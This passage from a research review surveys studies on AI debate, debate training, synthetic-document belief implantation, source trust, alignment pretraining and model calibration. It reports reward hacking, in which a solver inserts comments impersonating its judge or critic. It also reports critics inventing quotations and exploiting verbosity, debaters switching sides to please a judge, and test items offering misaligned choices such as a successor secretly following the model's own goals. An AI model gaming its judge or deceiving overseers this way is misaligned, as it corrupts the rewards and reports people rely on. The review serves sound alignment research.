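More recent evidence on judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people read debates about unfamiliar developments in science and technology between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that had received no special training. People picked the true one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy went from 51.3% before a consultancy to 48.8% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance.

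The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may be a return towards that level. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. When several similar AI judges discussed a debate, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it.

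*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge usually checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

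The team then removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening speech. A later post by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Subject | Stronger model / judge | Debate with rebuttals | Opening speech only | Solution only, no critic |
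|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
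| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.729 |

Rebuttals changed the score by less than 0.02 in seven of the eight rows and lowered it by 0.05 in the other. Where a critic helped, one good objection was enough. For gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did as well with the solution alone as with debate. The post counts this case as a success because debate beat a consultancy in which the model kept defending its solution, but debate only avoided the harm done by that one-sided advocacy.

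These critics were free to agree with the solution, and a commenter objected that the method is closer to an assisted grader than to adversarial debate. A single objection can also be enough for these problems, because a critic can name an input that makes a program fail and the judge can test it. The objection that honesty is simpler to learn can't be tested this way. Its strength depends on whether overseers make systematic errors, which the reply discusses. Elasky and colleagues also did not train any models, and they leave open whether rebuttals would be more useful in training.

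### Training that improves the debater's answers

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how debate training affects the debater's own answers. They trained one model both to solve competition mathematics problems, as Alice, and to criticise the solutions, as Bob. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, r, and Bob's was 1 − r, apart from penalties for breaking the format or length rules. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results, except in a separate comparison run where it determined Alice's reward.

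When the team trained Alice without a critic, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept increasing. Alice had learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. This is close to what the claim in the running example predicts, except that an AI judge replaces the human overseers.

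Adding Bob largely prevented this. Accuracy stayed near its peak, and the peak was slightly higher.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Alice began at just under 67%, so most of the improvement came from practising with a judge, and the critic added about 2 points. The stability matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But some of the stability may come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent about half their training on Bob.

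Bob's behaviour is less encouraging if we want models to concede good points. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming a solution reduced his reward. He learned to point out steps Alice had skipped, which could be a real fault, and to quibble over the wording of the problem. When his critiques had no length limit, he won almost every time by being verbose. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

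Rebuttals did help when the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Adding a third turn, in which Alice answered Bob, kept the judge reliable for longer and made Alice's solutions more accurate. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no such benefit. This fits the finding about opening speeches, since a judge who can check an objection doesn't need to hear the answer to it. Most judges of alignment claims would be more like the weakened one.

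But the speeches that helped the weakened judge were badly argued. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and Alice answered in bold type and capital letters. Alice got better at mathematics while learning to argue badly, and we can't detect the bad arguing by marking her final answers right or wrong. When a model reasons about a contested claim, its argument is most of what we can assess.

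Other recent results also show answers improving more readily than critiques. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* imitates training by generating several speeches and keeping the most successful. According to Kenton and colleagues, critiques made the answers more accurate, but optimising the critic added little. The Arcadia team worries that models will become compelling faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify.

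### Beliefs, judges and votes

Questions without an agreed answer raise another problem, because the judge may already have an opinion. For an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. One of the question collections included "Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) a threat to humanity?" They kept 145 questions on which every model gave a consistent answer, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against those beliefs.

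All four models were more persuasive in debates when they defended their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. Yet when another model compared individual arguments, it usually rated the ones that went against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's opinions may explain part of this. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If it shared most of the debaters' beliefs, a model defending its own belief would usually also be defending the judge's. When the team let the debaters choose a side and described a judge who disagreed with them, they often switched to the judge's side. The study involved no training, but rewarding models for winning such debates would probably strengthen this sycophancy.

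Developers could instead take the reward from many people's votes. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, trained models to score arguments using Kialo's impact votes. Their system plans a speech by imagining a tree of replies. It gives each argument x an immediate score f₀(x) for how strongly it attacks or supports the messages above it, then subtracts for the best reply an opponent could make:

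fₖ(x) = f₀(x) − γ × max fₖ₋₁(reply to x),

where k is the number of further replies to consider and γ reduces the weight of each later one. Suppose the objection that honesty is simpler to learn scores 0.6, the answer about overseers' regular errors scores 0.7, and γ is 0.5. Looking one reply ahead, the objection is worth only 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.25.

This method is one of the few that score an objection by how well it holds up against a reply. Human listeners also found the system more persuasive than a rival system. But it uses the scores only to plan its speeches, not to train the underlying language model. If used as a training reward, the scores would also have the usual bias of votes towards views the voters already hold.

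### A model that judges its own moral arguments

The study closest to contested claims, also from Google DeepMind, appeared in October 2026. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a small version of Google's Gemma 4 for the quality of its moral arguments, hoping that a model that argues better would also judge better. There was no answer key or outside judge, so the model ranked its own work.

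The team took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables*. In each, a logic program confirmed that a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, including utilitarianism and Kant's duty-based ethics. For each combination of dilemma and viewpoint, it wrote eight answers and compared all 28 possible pairs. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the pair counted as a tie if its preference changed.

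Training then converted these results into a strength s for each answer, using the formula

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ)),

where a value of ν above 1 leaves room for ties. If ν is 2 and two answers are equally strong, each wins a third of the time and they tie in the remaining third. After a deduction for being longer than the other answers in its group, an answer became more likely if its score beat the average of the other seven, and less likely if it fell short.

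Before training, the team checked the model's judgement against human ratings of short arguments. When the model picked the same argument regardless of the order in which the pair was shown, it picked the one people rated higher 78.5% of the time. So the reward reflected something people value in an argument.

The next table shows the model's results on tests it had not trained on. For comparison, the last column shows the results of the untrained model with four carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

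| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

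Training more than halved the share of ambiguous dilemmas in which the order of the options changed the verdict, but it did not make the model a better judge. The model's sycophancy hardly changed, as measured by whether it sided with whichever party to a conflict told the story. It accepted the user's framing more often, an increase that also appeared when a larger model rated the same answers. It also became slightly worse at choosing the moral of a fable, the only test here with an agreed answer. The four examples made the model even more consistent than training did, so consistency is easy to produce and is weak evidence of good judgement.

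The model began using "must" and "should" more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. Words such as "though" often introduce a concession, so a model that writes this way might defend the claim about human approval and deception in the same terms however the user presented it, without mentioning that later checks could catch some of the deception.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, on a single small model, so the size of the effects is uncertain. Two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, gave similar gains in consistency and somewhat more sycophancy. The eight answers competed without replying to one another, so the experiment is good evidence against rewarding arguments just for seeming strong, but not against learning from threads.

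The researchers suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict relies on the easiest premise available, which is whatever the user supplied. An opponent rewarded for attacking such premises might have made that strategy fail, much as Bob's critiques discouraged tricks in mathematics. Someone would still have to decide whether each attack was fair, and the trained model would be a poor judge. When it compared pairs of human-written arguments, its preference changed with their order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

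## Does a model believe a claim less when it reads the rebuttal too?

A thread that rebuts a claim also states it, and next-token training rewards a model for predicting both. Let c be the opening claim of the running example, about human approval and deception, and let r be the objection that honesty is simpler to learn. The loss on the pair is

−log p(c, r) = −log p(c) − log p(r | c).

The first term is the same as it would be for an essay containing only the claim, because the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. A later rebuttal can affect training only through the second term. This effect may be too weak to keep a model trained on many refutations of a claim from believing it.

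A model can become more likely to produce a sentence without believing it. For example, it can complete a flat-earth slogan and still answer that the earth is round. Researchers have tested whether models also come to believe what they read by training them on documents that state something false and carry a warning.

### Documents with a warning attached

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning on 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news events to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, a language model generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. The team then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

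The team tested belief in several ways besides asking the model about the claim. For the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), the model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. In another test, the team told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. The model's belief in most of the claims held up well on these tests, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge.

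In one test that resembled a rebuttal chain, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false claim for four turns. The trained models mostly kept their belief and often argued back, while models that had only read the claim in a prompt often abandoned it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Its models, trained to accept facts listed in a prompt, believed those facts more than ordinary prompted models did, but gave way to push-back more than models trained on documents about one fact. A rebuttal that a model first sees in conversation may therefore come too late to change its belief, so it is more important to know whether a rebuttal works during training.

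Slocum and colleagues also added warnings to the training documents. The table includes some informal experiments from *gabeorosan's shortform*, a forum user's follow-up to a paper on "negation neglect".

| Warning | Source | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence above the document saying that it is synthetic and meant to instil a falsehood | Slocum and colleagues | Lower only for claims that contradict basic knowledge |
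| The same sentence, plus a note of which parts are false | Slocum and colleagues | The same |
| A notice of falsehood inside a training chat | Slocum and colleagues | The same |
| An instruction above the document to pretend that the claim is true | Slocum and colleagues | None left for claims that contradict basic knowledge; partly lower for others |
| The same instruction at the start of a training chat | Slocum and colleagues | None left for any type of claim |
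| "The document below is false" | gabeorosan | Little change |
| Naming a known fiction author as the writer | gabeorosan | Clearly lower |
| A credible expert saying that the document is false | gabeorosan | Clearly lower |

When the team asked whether a marked document was trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the document was false. But during training, they either didn't use this ability or absorbed the claim anyway. Slocum and colleagues think the instruction to pretend worked because it put the model into a role, so training changed how the model played that role without changing its ordinary answers.

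These warnings had an advantage over a rebuttal because they came before the claim. With a warning w in front, the first term of the loss becomes −log p(c | w), so the model could in principle learn to expect the false claim only after a warning. For plausible claims, this mostly didn't happen. The model can't learn to make the claim depend on a rebuttal further down the thread, because it predicts the claim before it reads the rebuttal.

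The advantage of a rebuttal is that it gives reasons. The disclaimers in these experiments were brief, and about 500 tokens of confident assertion followed them. In a thread, the objection can be as long as the claim, and the model has to learn to predict its argument. Danielson and colleagues found that human readers learn more from an explicit refutation than from a mere mention of both views, which gives some reason to hope that including the argument matters. The expert's denial is the marking most like a reply in a thread. It did better than a bare label, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one person's informal experiments. Neither model study tested a reply that argues against the claim, and both marked claims as false rather than disputed.

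Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave a false claim before training predicted fairly well whether the model would come to believe it. The claim about approval and deception is already plausible, so it probably belongs with the claims for which a label made almost no difference. However, belief usually appeared only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents about a single claim, and the whole LessWrong crawl contains 45,933 posts on all subjects. Few contested claims will get that much coverage in a collection of threads, although one that recurs throughout a forum might.

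### Learning which sources to trust

A model could reduce the damage by discounting writers who are often wrong. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to do this. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions about each alias. Every statement began with one of two random tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers to the questions and the other only for statements that didn't.

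The team then trained the model on new statements with no questions attached, so the tags were the only clue to which ones to trust. The model later answered questions slightly but consistently better when the alias had the reliable tag. But in the first round it had also absorbed some of the unreliable statements, even though this could make its training answers worse. The researchers suspect that it simply learned to associate names that appeared together.

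*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test with invented news sources. TechNews and BusinessNews gave conflicting descriptions of what fictitious chatbots do, and further training text confirmed one or the other. The model then had to say what other chatbots do, having read only the two conflicting descriptions of them.

| How often the other text confirmed TechNews | How often the model repeated TechNews on new chatbots |
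|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Both experiments gave the model something to check the sources against. A forum offers some material for such checks. If one commenter keeps misreporting what papers found and another reports them correctly, a model that has also read the papers might learn to give more weight to the second commenter's objections. But reporting a paper's results correctly is only weak evidence that a commenter is right about whether approval training leads to deception, and the training text contains no confirmed answers to that question.

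Without such answers, a model may favour claims for their style and their agreement with other text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote each of them two conflicting biographies in different styles. After training on both, LLaMA2-7B favoured the facts in the newspaper-style version over those in the novel-style version 63.9% of the time, and over those in the social-media version 60.7% of the time. It also favoured well-spelled text over badly spelled text. When the team attributed facts to made-up newspapers, the model came to favour facts from whichever newspaper agreed with more of the other training text.

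These preferences are moderate, but they could lead a model to discount rebuttals. If the running example's opening claim came from a polished essay and the objection from a hurried comment, style alone would favour the claim. A preference for agreement with the majority would also favour whichever view is more common on the forum, so a model that learned to trust regulars who agree with each other would be treating popularity as reliability.

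A source's apparent standing matters less in other settings. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, or to cite none, the model's belief hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat. Their fine-tuning documents all agreed with one another, so the model didn't have to resolve conflicts between sources in them. A thread contains such conflicts, which may be why an expert's denial had an effect in gabeorosan's experiments.

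### When both sides are consistent

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines whether training on contradictory documents tends to favour the truth by itself. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. In one version, the errors were random. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

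Krestnikov scored each model by

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)),

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced. A model that only copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. The usual test, which compares the right answer with a single wrong one, is misleading here. If an error can take 12 forms and a model divides half its probability equally among them, each gets about 4%. The right answer then wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for the truth.

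With random errors, the largest of the original models (86 million parameters) gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0%, while smaller ones showed no preference for them. With a consistent false rule, models of every size failed to prefer the correct solutions, and the largest gave them a share of 49.3% when the right and wrong solutions were equally long. The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only a single step of each solution, where the largest model gave the correct solutions 55.6%. In another experiment, on models with up to 3 billion parameters, errors that followed a pattern the models could learn reduced the correct share from about 5 points above 50% to about 7 below it.

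If this carries over to argument, training would help a model reject careless mistakes, such as a commenter's misremembered figure, more than it would help the model choose between two worked-out views. Both sides of the running example are consistent, and next-token training could preserve a false view based on a simple principle as easily as a true one.

That is a large extrapolation from arithmetic, and Krestnikov's contradictions were in separate texts. A thread puts both sides in one text, so the model learns to predict the second side after reading the first. This may teach it how the views bear on each other, but the loss doesn't indicate which view is right.

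### Knowing, believing and acting

So far, "learning a claim" could mean several things, and they are especially easy to confuse when the claim is about AI models.

| Outcome | In the running example | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the claim | The model can state it and the objections to it | Ask why some people expect approval training to produce deceit |
| Believing it | The model treats it as true when reasoning about something else | Ask for a plan to check a model's work, without mentioning deceit |
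| Acting as it describes | The model deceives the people who rate its own work | Set a task on which a false report would earn a higher rating |

Developers want a model to know the claim, even if it is false, so that it can argue about alignment. They also want its belief in the claim to match the evidence, but they don't want it to act as the claim describes, however strong the arguments are. A rebuttal might therefore succeed without removing any knowledge, and a test that only has the model complete the sentence "Training on human approval will lead a capable model to…" would not detect this.

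Experiments show that a model can have one of these outcomes without another. Slocum and colleagues' gravity model used the false law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Berglund and colleagues also trained models on descriptions of chatbots, such as "Pangolin answers in German". With enough paraphrases of each description, even small models could recall what a chatbot was supposed to do. But when asked to respond as the chatbots would, GPT-3 behaved as described only 17% of the time, compared with about 2% for a model not trained on the descriptions.

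Anthropic has proposed a training method that relies on the same distinction. The model first trains on documents about the principles it should follow and the reasons for them, and later on examples of the right behaviour, which teach it to apply those principles.

Rewards can also lead a model to act on what it has read. Berglund and colleagues took a model that had read about the German-speaking chatbot and trained it to write film reviews as that chatbot. It earned up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 for writing in German, though the prompt never mentioned German. The model soon wrote in German 88% of the time and earned about 9.2 points per review. A similar model that hadn't read about the chatbot never learned to write in German and stayed at about 0.9 points.

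In the running example, a longer thread might describe errors the overseers regularly make. Even if later messages convinced the model that approval training rarely leads to deceit, it would still know about the errors, and a later stage of training might reward it for exploiting them. The extra risk is hard to estimate because models also discover such tricks on their own. For example, Kenton and colleagues' mathematics solver learned to impersonate its judge without anyone describing the method.

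### Training on accounts of AI behaviour

The claim in the running example is about AI systems like the model reading it, so believing the claim could directly affect how the model behaves. A model that expects AI assistants to deceive people might deceive them when it plays an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*, and they tested it by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

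Each of the four models was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, which includes the usual discussion of AI, and another on the same kind of text with most documents about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's. These synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and plot summaries.

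The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action, such as building a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that secretly follows the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from the article questions, while the textbook questions tested whether any effect carried over to other situations. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before they were trained as assistants.

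| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples lowered the score far more than removing the discussion of AI did, and the effect also appeared on the textbook questions. Adding bad examples had a small effect that didn't appear on those questions. The models with added aligned documents also scored 2 to 4 points lower on average on general ability tests.

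All four models were then trained as assistants in the same way, on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Assistant training may correct bad behaviour more easily when the model has a clear representation of that behaviour. If so, a thread that describes deception in detail might do less harm than its content suggests.

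Before assistant training, a model that picks an option for "an AI assistant" is predicting what such an assistant would do, so the test measures something between belief and action. The fall from 45% to 9% shows that the documents changed this prediction. That change may or may not affect what a model does in a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that single choices are a simple test and that their models were too weak for realistic tasks. They also trained each version only once because of the cost.

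A later experiment gives reason to doubt that the effect changes how stronger models behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, and another copy on the same number about misaligned AI. Both copies, and a third trained on neither set, then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems. On the original questions, the three ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In chat tests, the two copies trained on the documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. In tests where the models carried out tasks, all three behaved about the same on average.

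The main limit of both studies for the question of threads is that they varied what the documents described, not how people argued about it. The two sets of synthetic documents took similar forms and differed mainly in which option the AI chose, and both explained why it had rejected the other. Neither study compared a model that read a claim with its rebuttal to one that read the claim alone. The filter doesn't separate the effects of claims and rebuttals either, because it removed essays like Cotra's along with objections to them. So the fall from 45% to 31% could come from losing the arguments for deceptive AI, the stories about evil computers, or even the replies that repeated a claim in order to reject it.

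A direct experiment could train three copies of one model. The first would train on essays making the claim about human approval, and the second on the same essays followed by rebuttals. The third would train on the same text as the second, but with the loss computed only on the rebuttals, which removes the −log p(c) term. Separate tests would then measure each copy's knowledge, belief and conduct.

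Less belief is better for the cake and gravity claims, but not for every claim. In the running example, the last message only narrows the claim, so a model trained on the thread should accept the narrower claim rather than reject it entirely or still believe the opening message.

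## Do models trained on disagreement state uncertainty better and change their minds for good reasons?

A model that has read the whole thread on human approval and deception should give the narrower claim a higher probability than the original, but it still needs a specific probability for each. A model is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 70% are true, and likewise at every other level.

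The Brier score is a common way to grade probabilities. With pᵢ for the probability given to statement i, and oᵢ equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false,

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Lower is better. Suppose seven of ten statements turn out to be true.

| The model's probabilities | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0.5² | 0.25 |
| 70% for all ten | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² | 0.21 |
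| 90% for all ten | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² | 0.25 |
| 90% for the true ones, 20% for the false ones | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.2² | 0.019 |

The model in the last row is a little underconfident, but it is far more useful than the perfectly calibrated model in the second row, whose confidence doesn't separate true statements from false ones. The last model has the better Brier score because the score also measures that separation.

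Nobody can compute either measure for an unsettled claim, because both need the outcome. If a model gives the running example a 70% probability, its penalty is either 0.09 or 0.49, and we don't know which. Even if someone settled the claim, a single outcome couldn't show whether 70% was the right probability.

Other kinds of training also affect confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. On average, tuning improved accuracy by 3.7% but worsened the Brier score by 6.5% and the expected calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. A fair comparison of models trained on threads and on essays must therefore give both the same instruction tuning. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition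 in Large Language Models* (2025) trained calibration directly by fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on confidence reports. This improved its calibration on new questions in the same domain, but the method needs questions with known answers.

### What can stand in for an outcome

One substitute is a forecast that will resolve, such as whether, in a planned experiment, models whose raters see only part of their work will report false results more often than models whose raters see all of it. The Brier score can score such forecasts, although a model could forecast the experiment well and still misjudge what it implies for future systems. For judgements about how strong an objection is, expert ratings like those in LMCA can replace outcomes, but they don't measure how likely the claim itself is to be true.

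Consistency is a third option. ACCoRD checks it between related probabilities, and He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, check it over time. If you expect to be more confident after thinking about a claim, you should already be more confident now. A rational reasoner's changes of mind should therefore be unpredictable from the starting point. The score is the coefficient M in

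change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error.

If M is 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% gains 5 percentage points more per step of reasoning than a claim that starts at 30%. He et al. call this entrenchment. They had GPT-4o estimate the confidence that six models expressed as they reasoned about forecasting questions, ChangeMyView posts and whether to accept scientific papers. The next table averages the published scores for the runs without special instructions.

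| Subject | One model reasoning alone | Two copies debating |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.031 | −0.014 |
| ChangeMyView posts | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 0.123 |

When models reasoned alone, they became most entrenched on ChangeMyView, and adding an opponent there made almost no difference. But the debate scores are noisy, and only three of the 18 behind these averages differ significantly from zero. More entrenched set-ups also had worse Brier scores on forecasts, which suggests the entrenchment measure captures a real fault, but He and colleagues found no such link on paper decisions.

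M has a serious flaw, because a model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score of 0. A model can also look entrenched if it starts cautiously and states its real view only at the end. So we also need to know what makes a model change its mind.

### Updating, giving in and hedging

Suppose a user disputes the claim that training on human approval will lead a capable model to deceive its overseers. The probabilities below are invented, and a sensible reader might choose different ones.

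| The user's latest message | Model that updates on arguments | Model that gives in | Model that hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Overseers can check a sample of the work later, with better tools | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| You're wrong, they can check it later | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Everyone I know thinks you're wrong | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| I admit that nobody can establish what happened in much of the important work | 60% | 45% | 50% |

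The first model changes its confidence when the user gives a reason, but not when the user repeats it. It should also stay at perhaps 75% throughout on the narrower claim that the trained model will deceive people on work nobody can check, because the objection doesn't affect that claim. The second model changes its answer because the user insists. The third avoids embarrassing claims, but would score 0.25 on every forecast that resolves. The model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained on its own moral arguments hedged less without judging better, so less hedging isn't necessarily an improvement either.

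After the second message, the first and third models both give 50%, so a single reading can't distinguish them. A change of the right size can also happen for the wrong reason. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' changes of belief with the change Bayes' rule prescribes. Some models moved too little, and pressure from the user usually brought these closer to the right answer by accident. The second model in the table similarly passes through 50% as its estimate falls.

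*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) counts a change of answer as warranted if the support available at the time justified it, whether or not the new answer is correct. That standard works for unsettled claims. The opinion of "everyone I know" might be weak evidence if those people are well informed and reached their views independently, but repeating it adds no evidence. A test should also separate the argument from the person making it, as *MillStone* (2025) does by giving models human-written arguments on debatable issues under neutral prompts.

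### Confidence during a debate

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) found that models grew more confident as they debated. If opposition made them more careful, their confidence should tend to fall as a capable opponent answers them. Ten models took part in 60 debates on six policy motions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. It had seen its opponent's speeches from earlier rounds, but not from the current one. Because one side has to lose, the two bets should add up to about 100, so a higher total shows overconfidence without anyone having to decide who won.

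| Debaters | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates ending with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

Even when models were told they had a 50% chance of winning, their estimates of that chance rose. Asking them to consider why their opponent might win limited the rise to about 3 percentage points. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, putting their chance of winning at 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more than the models'.

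These bets are about winning, and a debater can expect to win with a case it thinks is false. The models tested, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also date from early 2025 or before, and no one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. Still, the result is a warning about assigning sides, because a model trained on transcripts of such debates would see speakers who stay confident after every objection.

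Cooperative exchanges have a similar problem. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discuss questions about cause and effect. Models that defended their answer against criticism became no less confident, and those that changed their answer were often considerably more confident afterward. The exchanges still corrected 577 wrong answers that a model had given with over 90% confidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview held too firmly to their own first answers but also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. The same model can have both faults, so training against one may not fix the other.

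Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to train the fault away. Five copies of a small model answered a question, saw one another's answers and confidence, and revised their own. Besides a reward for correct answers, each copy received a scaled version of

z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w),

where w is its confidence and z is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer costs about 0.1 and a wrong one about 2.3. Compared with training that rewarded only correct answers, and with equally varied starting answers, this raised accuracy in 15 of 16 results, by 1.6 points on average. The copies apparently learned something about whose answer to follow. But higher accuracy doesn't show that their confidence became better calibrated, and the reward needs an answer key.

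### Training a model both to resist and to accept

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) builds its training data from trees of messages. Its persuasion-balanced training is the closest of these methods to learning from threads, although each fork in a tree holds alternative versions of one speaker's reply rather than replies from different people.

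1. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answer a trivia question separately and then discuss it, for at most four turns. At each turn a model writes several alternative replies. When persuading, it tries logic, emotion and credibility, and when listening it tries being receptive and being resistant.
2. Every reply gets a point if its answer is right, plus all the points of the replies below it.
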